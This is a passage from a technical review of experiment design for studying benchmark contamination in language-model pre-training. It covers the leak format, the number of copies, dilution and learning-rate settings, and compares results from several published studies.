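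| Paraphrase or translation | The right answer after a differently worded question | A discussion or a translated version of the benchmark |

For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter also has to decide whether to include the wrong options. Bordt and colleagues leaked only the question followed by the correct option, which was enough because their evaluation picks the option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Wei and colleagues did the same for HellaSwag and PIQA, but leaked MMLU in its standard prompt, with all four options listed and the label of the correct one at the end. The answer is then a single letter, which is of little use unless the model also remembers the question or the options.

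### The first comparisons of form

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested whether it matters if the answers are leaked along with the input texts. They trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They trained one version without leaked test items, one with the items' input texts in its training data, and one with each text followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

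| Benchmark | No leak | Input text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (ROUGE-1) | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |
| SST-2 (accuracy, %) | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |

F1 and ROUGE-1 both measure how many words the model's answer or summary shares with a reference. Leaking the answer raised these scores more than leaking the text alone, as expected from the loss.

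The other two rows are weaker evidence. On SST-2, which asks whether a passage from a film review is positive or negative, the text-only leak seems to have worked better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the prompts and labels may have added noise. But 56% of the items are positive, so always answering "positive" would have beaten all three models. The MMLU scores are all below the 25% expected from guessing.

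Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of copies from 0 to 20. On SQuAD, SST-2 and MMLU, scores rose at first, started to fall at around ten copies, and in some cases ended below those of the clean model. They call this curve U-shaped, though it is an upside-down U. For the summaries, ROUGE scores kept rising, while a learned measure of quality rose and then fell. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, leaks did not raise scores significantly, perhaps because the corpus already contained some of the articles.

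SST-2 and MMLU scores were close to chance throughout, so the evidence for the decline comes mostly from SQuAD. Later and larger experiments generally did not reproduce it. Bordt and colleagues found that inflation grew steadily with the number of copies, and Kocyigit and colleagues saw a rise and fall for some language pairs but not on average.

In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) used continued pre-training to compare more forms of contamination. They classify leaks by how the dataset and each item are changed. A leak may contain only some of the items ("selection") or mix them with other documents ("distribution"). Within an item, it may leave something out ("masking"), change the wording, order or answer ("noising"), or add material such as wrong options ("augmenting"). Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they generally do not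 count questions without answers as contamination, because such text does not indicate the correct label.

They started from GPT-2 Large, continued its pre-training on the leaked items and 10,000 samples of web text, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary training examples for the task. For each form of leak, they also trained a comparison model on the same number of examples in the same form, none from the test set. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on SQuAD and on the Children's Book Test, where the model chooses the word missing from a story.

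| Form of the leak | SQuAD, leaked | SQuAD, counterpart | Children's Book Test, leaked | Children's Book Test, counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and unchanged | 53.38 | 52.44 | 52.06 | 44.19 |
| Unchanged, mixed with web text | 52.76 | 51.90 | 50.82 | 42.85 |
| Without the passage | 38.77 | 44.62 | 46.51 | 40.77 |
| With answers written by GPT-3.5 | 52.72 | 50.63 | 49.59 | 49.02 |
| Wrong options added (SQuAD) or removed (Children's Book Test) | 48.08 | 51.30 | 51.46 | 50.01 |
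| With extra text in the passage | 53.58 | 52.94 | 49.09 | 50.46 |

A model that had only the fine-tuning scored 41.76% on SQuAD. The unchanged leak raised that score by 11.6 points, but its counterpart raised it by 10.7 points without any test items. The 0.9-point difference is about one standard deviation across the three runs. On the Children's Book Test, the unchanged leak beat its counterpart by a much more convincing 7.9 points. On three summarisation datasets the two were nearly level. Comparing the leaks only with the fine-tuned model would have mistaken practice at the task for inflation, by a different amount for each form.

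Palavalli and colleagues also found that leaking SQuAD questions and answers without their passages left the model worse at SQuAD than no further pre-training. They attribute this to the mismatch with the test, which includes the passage. But fine-tuning afterwards taught every model the correct format, which may have hidden some differences between the leaked forms. GPT-2 Large was also an old and weak model by 2024, and its original training data is not public.

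### Newer results on format

Kocyigit and colleagues found a much larger difference between complete and partial leaks. They inserted translation examples as the source sentence alone, the target sentence alone, or both sentences in the test's exact prompt format, which puts the name of the language before each sentence. The pairs inflated scores by up to 30 BLEU points in the 8B model and about 9 in the 1B model. Either sentence alone had small and inconsistent effects, with gains hardly larger on the leaked test set than on the following year's. Adding more copies increased the average inflation from pairs but made little difference for single sentences.

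They then leaked both sentences once each, late in training, as separate texts with no labels. This inflated scores more than leaking the target alone, even though the loss contains no term that links two separate texts. The effect was larger when the two sentences were in the same batch than when they were in different ones, but still smaller than for a prompted pair. Adding the source helped the 8B model more than the 1B model. A model that can already translate may connect a sentence with its translation even when they appear in separate texts. This explanation is tentative because the result comes from averages over noisy language pairs.

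Hubble provides the clearest evidence that the format of the leak has to match the format of the test. Wei and colleagues leaked WinoGrande in two formats, using different items for each. The infill format is a sentence with the correct word filled in. The multiple-choice format is a sentence with a blank, followed by a question, two options and the correct choice. When they tested leaked items in the other format, accuracy was lower than on items the model had never seen. For items leaked as multiple choice and tested as infill, leaking more copies could reduce accuracy further. If they had tested each item only in the other format, they might have concluded that the leak was harmless, or even that the items had not leaked.

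The evidence on paraphrases conflicts. In another Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of each MMLU question with different paraphrases by GPT-4.1 mini. Both the 1B and the 8B model then scored no better than chance on the original questions. But when they paraphrased invented biographies in the same way, the 8B model, given only a person's name, picked out the right personal details more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. So models can learn facts very well from paraphrases, and the failure on MMLU may have more to do with the models. After the 100 billion tokens of training used in this experiment, the ordinary Hubble 8B scores only 28% on MMLU, barely above chance.

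In more capable models, paraphrases can inflate scores substantially. Spiesberger and colleagues found that rewritten MuSR puzzles raised accuracy by about as much as exact copies. Bordt and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a 13B Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points from rephrased benchmark questions. Bordt and colleagues left paraphrases out of their own design because they thought their models were too small to benefit, so testing them could have made such leaks look safer than they are. The Hubble result seems to support this reasoning, but both positive results come from fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the training method. Pre-training experiments that leak only exact copies therefore omit a potentially important kind of leak, especially as Spiesberger and colleagues found many reworded test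 problems in real training data.

### Scattered questions and whole test files

The last step is to put the text into the corpus. Bordt and colleagues insert each question at a random position, with a document separator before and after it. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues also put separators around each test item, and they make sure that no item is split across two training sequences, as ordinary documents often are. The separators make each question the start of a new document, much as it is in an evaluation without worked examples, rather than a continuation of unrelated text.

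Experimenters can scatter test questions across documents to simulate leaks through many separate pages, such as a Wikipedia article that quotes a few benchmark items, or insert a whole test file as one document to simulate a crawler downloading the dataset from a public repository. A model trained on the whole file can also learn the order of the questions. This may have happened to Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which continued from one test question to others in the same set.

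Bordt and colleagues suspect that leaking a test set as a whole file affects scores about as much as leaking its items one at a time, but is easier to detect. The results of Palavalli and colleagues give a little support to the claim about scores, since mixing the test items with web text lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on SQuAD and 1.2 on the Children's Book Test. *Excess Separability* points out that a method designed to recognise a dataset as a file cannot detect items that leak one at a time. Experiments that evaluate such a method therefore have to insert the whole file.

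Bordt and colleagues estimate that 10,000 questions come to about half a million tokens. These fill nearly 250 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the training program shuffles the sequences, as is common, only the 40 or so questions within each sequence stay together. If the experimenter keeps the sequences in order, they take up about a quarter of one Hubble batch, so the leak occurs in a short burst at one point in training.

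Leaking a whole file also gives every item the same number of copies, and leaves no held-out items unless the experimenter removes some first. Scattered questions are usually better for measuring score inflation, because the experimenter can randomly assign each one its own number of copies.

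## Setting the number of copies, the number of epochs and the dilution

If each question can have its own number of copies, the experimenter has to choose those numbers, the number of passes through the corpus, and the amount of other text to train on. Researchers have made very different choices, and some results that seem to contradict each other come from experiments whose doses differ a thousandfold.

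### Units for the dose

Suppose a corpus contains k copies of a test item and training makes e passes, or epochs, over the corpus. The model then trains on the item

x = k · e

times, which is its number of exposures. If there are n leaked items with t tokens each on average, and the run presents D tokens in total (counting repeats), the leaked share of the training data is

s = n · t · x / D

The dilution, meaning the ratio of other tokens to leaked ones, is (1 − s) / s.

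Bordt and colleagues work out a typical case, in which their 10,000 benchmark questions come to about half a million tokens and their model with 774 million parameters trains on 15.5 billion tokens. One copy of each question is therefore about 0.003% of the training data, a dilution of roughly 31,000 to 1. With 144 copies of each, the share would be nearly 0.5%. One copy of each question would make up only 0.0002% of a run of 210 billion tokens, and about 0.000003% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

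The leaked share doesn't determine the number of exposures per question. Ten thousand questions with one copy each take up as much of the corpus as a hundred questions with a hundred copies each, but the model is far more likely to memorise the hundred. Experimenters should report both the leaked share and the number of exposures per question. In continued pre-training, they should also state whether D covers only the continuation or everything the checkpoint was trained on, since the two can differ by a factor of several hundred.

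The contaminated share of a corpus also depends on what counts as leaked. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) continued training time series forecasting models on daily rainfall records. They inserted 180 different stretches of 576 days each, with ten for every combination of three forms (exact copies, near-duplicates and blends with other records) and six numbers of copies (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32). Because the numbers of copies sum to 63, this makes 10 × 3 × 63 = 1,890 insertions, or 19.1% of a corpus of 9,890 stretches. Exact copies alone make up 6.4%.

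| Experiment | Exposures per item | Leaked share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, models trained from scratch | 4 to 144 | About 0.003% for each copy of 10,000 questions, in the 774M model |
| *Train Once, Answer All* | 4 to 144 | 0.05% |
| Hubble | 1 to 256 | 0.016% or 0.08%, including passages and biographies |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 1 to 3,162 | 0.02% to 0.2% for a single copy, depending on model size |
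| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 320 | 19.1% |
| *Gaperon* | Several hundred at the higher shares | Up to 75% of the last stage |

### Model size, copies and training tokens

Bordt and colleagues varied the number of parameters, the number of copies and the number of training tokens. They express the number of tokens as a Chinchilla multiple, named after a 2022 DeepMind model whose developers estimated that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. 1x Chinchilla is therefore about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now usually train on many more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained at over 10x.

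In the first series, all models trained on 7 billion tokens. With four copies of each question in the training data, the 124M model scored 5 percentage points higher on those questions than on held-out ones, and the 1.6B model scored 20 points higher. In the second series, the 124M model trained on increasing amounts of text. With twelve copies, the gain was 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, but at 15 times the optimal number it was too small to distinguish from zero.

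In the third series, every model trained at 1x, so the larger models also had more text. The table gives the gain over held-out questions in percentage points. (The paper gives the third level as 32 copies in some places and 36 in others.)

| Parameters | Held-out accuracy | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
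| 350M | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774M | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

The last column seems to show larger models gaining less from a leak, but this is a ceiling effect. With 144 copies all four models answer 95% or 96% of the leaked questions correctly, and the larger ones start from a higher score. It helps to divide the gain by the room for improvement:

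(leaked accuracy − held-out accuracy) / (100 − held-out accuracy)

By this measure, four copies close 10% of the gap in the smallest model, 20% in the next, and a little over 30% in the two largest, while 144 copies close at least 90% in all of them. An experiment that used only 144 copies would not have shown the effect of model size.

Each further copy also adds less. In the 350M model, the first four copies add an average of 2.7 points each, but the average over all 144 is about a third of a point. Four copies added 15 points in the 774M model, and Bordt and colleagues suggest from this that a single copy could add as much as 3. This is an extrapolation, since the grid has no single-copy condition.

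The effect of training length is less regular in short runs. Inflation should fall as the model trains on more text, but twelve copies raised the 124M model's score by 14.7 points at 1x and 18 points at 2x. Sampling error may explain this difference. The drop to no gain at 15x is much too large to be sampling error, and the later experiment also supports a real decline.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk scattered leaked questions evenly through the 210 billion tokens used to train OLMo-2-1B-Exp. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, so this was 7x Chinchilla. Four copies raised accuracy by about one point and 144 copies by 19. For the 1.6B model in the earlier grid, which is almost the same size but was trained on less than a sixth as much text, the gains were 15.6 and 43.3 points. The effect also grew with model size across four models from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.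 The second study used a different architecture and corpus, but it isn't an independent replication because Bordt led both.

Nineteen points is still a lot, so a question that appears more than a hundred times can remain a serious problem at 7x, even though long training runs make a handful of copies nearly harmless.

### One copy can lower the loss and leave the score unchanged

All these benchmarks are multiple-choice. Schaeffer and colleagues instead leaked MATH, a set of competition problems that require a written solution. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters at 1x Chinchilla, with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole 5,000-problem test set. One copy is 1.4 million tokens, so 3,162 copies are 4.4 billion tokens, nearly two thirds of the largest model's token budget and more than the entire budget of any smaller model.

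With ten copies or fewer, the contaminated models solved hardly more problems than the clean models. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. But their loss on the reference solutions was already lower with one copy.

These results are compatible because a written solution has to survive a long series of predictions. If the average loss per token is ℓ, the probability of sampling a particular solution of T tokens is

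P = exp(−ℓ · T)

For a 100-token solution, halving the loss from 2 to 1 raises the probability of sampling the exact text from e^(−200) to e^(−100), and both are effectively zero. At a loss of 0.03, the probability is about 5%. In their main tests, Schaeffer and colleagues always took the most probable token instead of sampling, but the difficulty is similar because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. In a multiple-choice test, the right option only has to become more probable than a few others. This is probably why four copies have a clear effect on Bordt and colleagues' scores, while ten copies have no visible effect on the MATH scores.

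The same reasoning explains why memorised solutions are fragile. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions. The scoring software can also distort the top of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used evaluation program that marked about 30% of MATH's reference solutions wrong, so the score of a model that had memorised the entire test set would have seemed to level off at about 70%.

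They also fitted a scaling law to the loss for each number of copies R, with C for the compute used in training:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

E(R), the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316 copies. Almost every model trained on at least one copy had a lower loss than E(0), so by this fit a single copy lowered the loss more than any amount of further training on the clean corpus would.

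That conclusion depends on extrapolating from five small models to infinite compute, and memorisation may not be the only cause. The clean corpus was ordinary web text, whereas one copy of the test set contains 5,000 worked solutions in the same style and notation. A model could learn that style without memorising any particular solution, and because the whole test set leaked, there were no held-out problems for measuring how much of the drop came from learning the style. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the models on reworded problems and on problems with changed numbers, where scores stayed at or below 0.04% at every dose. This rules out any substantial gain in mathematical ability, but scores are much less sensitive than loss at low doses.

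The effect of later training also depended on the dose. Extending training to as much as 16x with new text lowered the loss on MATH in models with few copies and raised it in models with many. The dividing line was 32 copies in the 34M model but only one in the 93M model, perhaps because a larger model benefits more from each copy and further training can undo more of that benefit. Fine-tuning on MATH's training set lowered the test loss for models with fewer than ten copies, made no difference at ten, and raised it above that. An experiment with only one dose could therefore have found that fine-tuning lowers the test loss, raises it or leaves it unchanged.

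### Why a leak can be both potent and negligible

*The Contamination Paradox* (2025), a workshop paper by Schaeffer and several of the same colleagues, tries to reconcile the evidence that small leaks inflate scores with Bordt and colleagues' finding that long training can erase the effect. It explains memorisation by capacity, meaning the number of parameters, and "incentive", meaning the relative reduction in training loss that memorising the test data would bring. On this account, the dose is the proportion of training tokens that come from the benchmark.

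A short calculation shows how the incentive depends on the dose. With a leaked share s, the average training loss is

L = (1 − s) · L_other + s · L_leaked

If memorisation lowers the loss on leaked text by Δ, the average training loss falls by s · Δ, where s is the leaked text's share of the training data. Suppose Δ is 2. With one copy of 10,000 questions in 15.5 billion tokens, the average loss falls by about 0.00006, far less than the model can still gain by improving on everything else. If leaked text is 16% of the data, the average loss falls by 0.32.

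This fits the grid fairly well. More copies raise a leak's share of the training tokens, more training tokens lower it, and a larger model has more capacity to store the same text. In the 1x series, the last two effects oppose each other. From the smallest to the largest model, a given leak's share falls about thirteenfold while capacity rises by the same factor. Bordt and colleagues found no clear trend with model size in that series.

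The benchmark's share of the training data also helps to explain why the MATH scores jump at a hundred copies. A hundred copies make up 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest model's, both far more than the 0.05% in OLMo-2-1B-Exp. The finding that ten copies did not raise the scores applies to models with very little capacity and may not hold for larger ones.

However, the total share can't be the whole explanation. Bordt and colleagues leaked all their groups of questions within the same run, so the total share was identical for every group, yet the gains in the 124M model ranged from 6 to 54 points. The groups differed in the share taken up by each individual question. The share also doesn't reflect when the leak happens, although forgetting depends on how much text follows the leak.

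### Training on little besides the benchmark

By contrast, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, continued training four models directly on benchmark data because they lacked the compute to insert a leak into a real pre-training corpus. They added the data in stages: first the MMLU training set, then the training sets of all the other benchmarks, then the test prompts, and finally the test sets.

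The MMLU score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 rose from 42.95% to 51.61%, 52.15%, 56.04% and finally 96.34%. Of the 53-point gain, 13 points came before the model had trained on any test question, and the other 40 came from training on the test sets. The 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5 reached 75.05%, higher than the clean 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scored 64.5%.

Training without ordinary text also damaged the models. After training on MMLU's training set alone, LLaMA 2 fell from 12.96% to 2.43% on GSM8K, and from 25.88% to zero on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Phi-1.5 fell from 28.51% to 22.82% on GSM8K even when its training data included the GSM8K test set. Adding the right answers did not make up for the loss of whatever the model had used to solve the problems before. The experiment had no control run on other, clean text, so these figures combine the effect of the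 leak with the harm done by the training. They show how far deliberate cheating can move a score, but are a poor guide to the effect of an accidental leak.

*DCR* (2025), a study on quantifying contamination, limits contaminated text to 15% of the corpus to keep the model's general language ability from deteriorating. But 15% is still about 5,000 times the share that a single copy makes up in Bordt and colleagues' example.

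*Gaperon* kept some dilution but repeated the benchmark data many more times. For the last 100 billion tokens of training, the contaminated Garlic model saw ordinary training data mixed with training and test sets from over 40 benchmarks. The developers tried different proportions for the 8B model, and at the higher proportions it went through the benchmark data several hundred times. They expected massive gains, but the model needed 16% benchmark data just to match the average score of Qwen2-7B, a strong model of similar size. Raising the share further, up to 75%, brought smaller and smaller gains.

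Another variant, Pepper, is a better comparison model for Garlic than the early Young version. Pepper and Garlic share the first 3.9 trillion tokens of the 8B run and differ only in the last 100 billion, for which the developers trained Pepper on a mixture with more instruction data and no test sets. The comparison isn't exact, because the mixtures differ in other ways. The table gives English scores with five solved examples in the prompt.

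| Model size | ARC-Challenge, Pepper | ARC-Challenge, Garlic | HellaSwag, Pepper | HellaSwag, Garlic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.82% | 39.08% | 51.80% | 53.49% |
| 8B | 54.86% | 59.22% | 72.65% | 74.51% |
| 24B | 55.89% | 70.90% | 75.55% | 88.30% |

The 24B model gained 13 to 15 points, and the smallest model gained almost nothing. This agrees with the effect of size in the grid, although the three models also had different learning-rate schedules.

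Surprisingly, hundreds of passes over the test sets didn't produce near-perfect scores, although 144 copies did in much smaller models. The developers suggest that the rest of the mixture acted as regularisation, preventing the model from fitting the benchmarks completely. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The developers shuffled the answer options where they could, so memorising the letter of the correct answer wouldn't help, and the learning rate was low by that stage. The format of the leak may also have differed from that of the test. The developers found that when benchmark data made up more than 75% of the mixture, the model memorised it so literally that a slight change in the prompt's format could make its scores collapse.

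With such a heavy dose, a before-and-after comparison also mixes score inflation with the effects of test practice and damage to the model. On CareQA, a healthcare benchmark that the developers had left out of the collection, the score rose from 39.4% for Pepper to 55.2% with 8% benchmark data, then stayed about level up to 50%. The model had evidently learned something useful for tests in general, perhaps how to handle multiple-choice questions. But its free writing got worse. As the benchmark share went from zero to 50%, its grades for coherence, style and originality, given by another language model on a five-point scale, each fell by about half a point.

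### Why copies and epochs are not interchangeable

Eight copies of each question in one epoch and one copy in eight epochs both give eight exposures, but each additional epoch also repeats the rest of the corpus. The table shows this for 10,000 questions totalling half a million tokens.

| Design | Length of corpus | Tokens presented in total | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight copies, one pass | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.4% |
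| One copy, eight passes | 1 billion | 8 billion | 0.05% |
| One copy, eight passes over a shorter corpus | 125 million | 1 billion | 0.4% |

The second design puts eight times as much other text between exposures as the first, and takes eight times as much compute. The third uses the same amount of text as the first, but the model trains on the same surrounding documents repeatedly. This repetition can also matter. Bordt and colleagues found that a leak's effect on the loss disappeared when they continued training on fresh text, but never quite did when they kept reusing the same 100 million tokens.

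Yang and colleagues made a direct but weak comparison between copies within a pass and repeated passes. They scored Chronos, a forecasting model with 709 million parameters, after each of ten passes. Rainfall records with eight copies in the corpus were detectable after one pass (eight exposures), while records with one copy were still not detectable after ten passes (ten exposures). They write that this "suggests, rather than shows" that copies within a pass have more effect, because the two groups contained different records and were scored at different stages of training. Each group also had only ten records. Even if the difference is real, much of it may come from dilution, since the model did about eight times as much other training between exposures to a single-copy record.

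Magar and Schwartz's older results with BERT suggest little or no difference between copies and epochs at 50 exposures. However, in Bordt and colleagues' single-pass runs, questions whose copies happened to be spread most evenly through training showed more inflation than those whose copies were concentrated near the beginning or the end. Repeated epochs guarantee fairly even spacing, so they might produce more inflation than the same number of copies in a single pass. Until somebody runs all three designs in the table on the same items, it's safer to treat a dose in epochs as a different treatment from the same dose in copies.

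Including several copies of a question in a single pass is usually a better way to simulate a pre-training leak than training for several epochs. Developers normally train on most of their web text about once, and duplicates arise because several pages contain the same question.

### Choosing a range that includes one exposure

The lowest doses deserve the most attention, because accidental leaks often seem to be small. Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of web text for their benchmark questions, and the questions with high-overlap matches usually had fewer than ten of them. An experiment that tests only 16 to 256 copies would miss leaks of this size.

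Single copies are hard to study because the effect may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups of n questions, at the usual 5% significance level and an accuracy of p, an experimenter needs about

n = 15.7 · p(1 − p) / d²

questions in each group. With an accuracy near 50%, this is about 400 for a difference of 10 percentage points but 9,800 for a difference of 2. Measuring the loss as well as the accuracy helps, since the loss can change well before the answers do, but it doesn't show whether the score rose.

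It therefore makes sense to put most of the questions at zero copies and one copy, and to increase the number of copies by a constant factor from there. Here is one possible design for a benchmark of 13,700 questions with 50 tokens each:

| Copies | Questions | Inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 16 | 500 | 400,000 |
| 64 | 200 | 640,000 |

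Comparing the two large groups can detect a difference of about 2.6 points. The insertions total 1.54 million tokens, which is 0.006% of a 25-billion-token continuation and very unlikely to affect the model's general ability. In a continuation of only 1 billion tokens, they would make up 0.15%, so each exposure would be much less diluted. If resources allow, experimenters should run the design at two lengths to measure how much dilution matters.

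The 64-copy group mainly serves as a check on the procedure. If scores on even those questions are not inflated, the questions may have been inserted incorrectly or the leaked text's format may not match the test's. In that case, finding no effect at one copy is very little evidence that a single copy has no effect.

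## Setting the learning rate, its schedule and weight decay

The number of copies and the dilution determine how often a model trains on a leaked question, while the learning rate largely determines how much the model changes each time. The learning rate also controls how quickly later training overwrites that change. A higher rate makes a leak's effect stronger at first but shorter-lived, so two experiments with the same dose can lead to different conclusions if their learning rates differ.

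### How far one exposure moves the model

Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on a leaked item z. If training shifts the parameters by a small amount Δθ, the loss on z changes by about g_z · Δθ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Now take one step of plain gradient descent on a batch in which z makes up a share b of the tokens, and let g_rest be the average gradient of the other text. The loss on z then changes by

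ΔL(z) ≈ −η · b · ‖g_z‖² − η · (1 − b) · (g_z · g_rest)

The first term is the effect of training on z itself, which always lowers the loss in proportion to the learning rate η and to z's share of the batch. The second term is the effect of the surrounding text, which also occurs in the clean run, so comparing the two runs roughly removes it.

Batch size enters through b. In the translation experiments of Kocyigit and colleagues, a 100-token question makes up about 1/21,000 of the tokens in a step. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), which presents a method for proving that a dataset was in a model's training data, uses steps of 144 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the same question would make up about 1/1,475 of a step, or about 14 times as much. In the rainfall experiments of Yang and colleagues, a batch holds 16 records, so a single planted record makes up 1/16 of the step.

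The difference is probably smaller with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients (√v). Smaller batches give noisier and therefore larger gradients. If noise dominates, √v is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so the item's influence is proportional to η divided by that square root. A batch 14 times smaller would then raise the item's influence by a factor of 3.8. This fits Magar and Schwartz's observation that very small batches increased both memorisation and exploitation in BERT.

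The formula only holds for small steps, and it becomes less useful once the model has memorised the item. The loss on z is then near its minimum and g_z is close to zero, so almost any further change to the parameters raises the loss, and larger steps raise it more. A high learning rate therefore speeds up forgetting even if nothing in the later text contradicts the leaked answer.

Both effects appear in real training runs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk followed three batches through the training of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. The likelihood of each batch rose sharply just after the model trained on it, then much of that gain disappeared. Kocyigit and colleagues leaked 100 copies early in the training of their 8B model, and its German-to-English score jumped to around 70 BLEU, then fell to around 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Later leaks produced lower peaks, and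 Kocyigit and colleagues suggest the falling learning rate may explain this.

Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient whose overall size exceeds a set limit, can also change the size of an exposure. A batch full of surprising test items is more likely to exceed the limit than a batch with one such item. Kocyigit and colleagues mention clipping as a possible reason why test examples spread through training improved general translation more than the same examples inserted in one place.

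The second is the restart of the optimizer. AdamW normally gives the newest gradient a weight of about a tenth and spreads the rest of its influence over the following steps. After a restart from zero, the first gradient gets the full weight. Summed over all later steps at a constant learning rate, its total influence is about three times that of a normal gradient, before the division by √v. A warm-up has the opposite effect because its first steps use a learning rate close to zero. A leaked item in those steps could therefore get too large or too small a dose, depending on the settings. If a checkpoint's optimizer state is available, experimenters can measure the net effect by running two short continuations, one with that state and one without it.

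### Four ways to set the rate

Most large models of the past few years used the same kind of learning rate schedule. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3, BLOOM, Gopher, Pythia, Chinchilla and LLaMA were all trained with a warm-up followed by a cosine decay to 10% of the peak rate. A cosine decay lowers the rate slowly, then faster, then slowly again. An experimenter who continues training has to decide where on such a schedule to start, or whether to use a new one.

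The most faithful option is to resume the original learning rate schedule, because a leaked item then gets the same treatment as any other text at that point in training. Kocyigit and colleagues, whose baseline followed a cosine schedule, did this for all their branches, and Bordt and colleagues did it for OLMo.

But the experimenter can't vary the timing of a leak without also varying the learning rate. On a cosine schedule that falls to 10% of its peak, the rate is at 81% of the peak after 30% of training, 41% after 60% and 12% after 90%. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted their early, middle and late leaks at these points, so their comparison of timings may also be a comparison of learning rates that differ by a factor of up to about seven.

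The learning rate hardly changes when a short continuation starts early in a long run. Bordt and Pawelczyk followed OLMo-2-1B's schedule for 90,000 steps, about a twentieth of the original run, and a cosine schedule lowers the rate by less than 1% over that stretch. Their schedule was therefore close to a constant rate with a final decay.

Models that have finished pre-training have no learning rate schedule left to resume. Kocyigit and Yildirim trained theirs at a constant rate, set to the minimum that developers typically use in full pre-training, because the original runs had probably ended near that minimum. They don't give the number, but for a model with a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a common value, the usual minimum would be 3 × 10⁻⁵.

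A low learning rate disturbs the model's existing abilities less and imitates a leak near the end of pre-training reasonably well. It imitates an early leak poorly, because the model would have learned that leak at a much higher rate and then had much longer to forget it. A low rate also makes a short continuation a weaker test of whether a leak fades, since each later step overwrites less. At a low rate, Kocyigit and Yildirim still saw a clear spike on GSM8K, which shrank to almost nothing by the end of their 25 billion tokens.

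**Warming up again and decaying.** Developers who update a finished model with a lot of new text often want it to learn more than the minimum learning rate allows. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compares ways of doing this over 300 billion tokens of further training on mildly different data and 200 billion on very different data. The original learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴. The new schedules rose to half that peak, the same peak or twice it, and then decayed again.

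The models needed both the new warm-up and the new decay to adapt as well as possible to the new data. Higher peak learning rates led to more adaptation and more forgetting of the original data, but the differences between the three peaks were small. Models trained with a new warm-up even reached a lower loss on the new data than a model trained on the old and new data together.

These results are for loss on general text, so they don't directly show how a score on GSM8K or MMLU would change. They do imply that the learning rate affects drift, so the clean run needs the same new schedule as the contaminated one. If the learning rate is re-warmed, the experimenter should also record when each copy of the test data appears in the schedule, since a copy seen at the new peak rate can have several times the effect of one seen near the end.

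Some experimenters choose a learning rate as they would for fine-tuning, picking one that trains the model quickly and stably. Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B for 46,000 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁴, with no weight decay. This is adequate for testing whether a detector responds to a leak at all, but harder to defend in a study meant to estimate how much accidental leaks inflate scores.

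The influence of each exposure depends on batch size as well as learning rate. The rate in STAMP is only a third of the 3 × 10⁻⁴ peak above, but its batches are small. Compared with training at that peak on batches of 2.1 million tokens, each exposure in STAMP would be about 1.3 times as influential if the square-root estimate is right, and 4.7 times if influence is proportional to the item's share of the batch.

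The table lists the settings these studies used. Tokens per step and continuation length are partly calculated from other figures the studies report.

| Study | Policy | Learning rate | Text per step | Length of continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocyigit and colleagues | Resume the original cosine | Inherited from the baseline | 2.1 million tokens | 15,500 to 108,500 steps |
| Bordt and colleagues, OLMo-1B | Resume the original schedule | Inherited from OLMo | 4.2 million tokens | About 3,500 steps |
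| Kocyigit and Yildirim | Hold a typical final rate | Small and constant; no number given | About 4 million tokens | About 6,000 steps |
| *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (no leaks) | Warm up again and decay | Peaks of 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 200 or 300 billion tokens |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Choose a new rate | 10⁻⁴ | 147,000 tokens | 46,000 steps |
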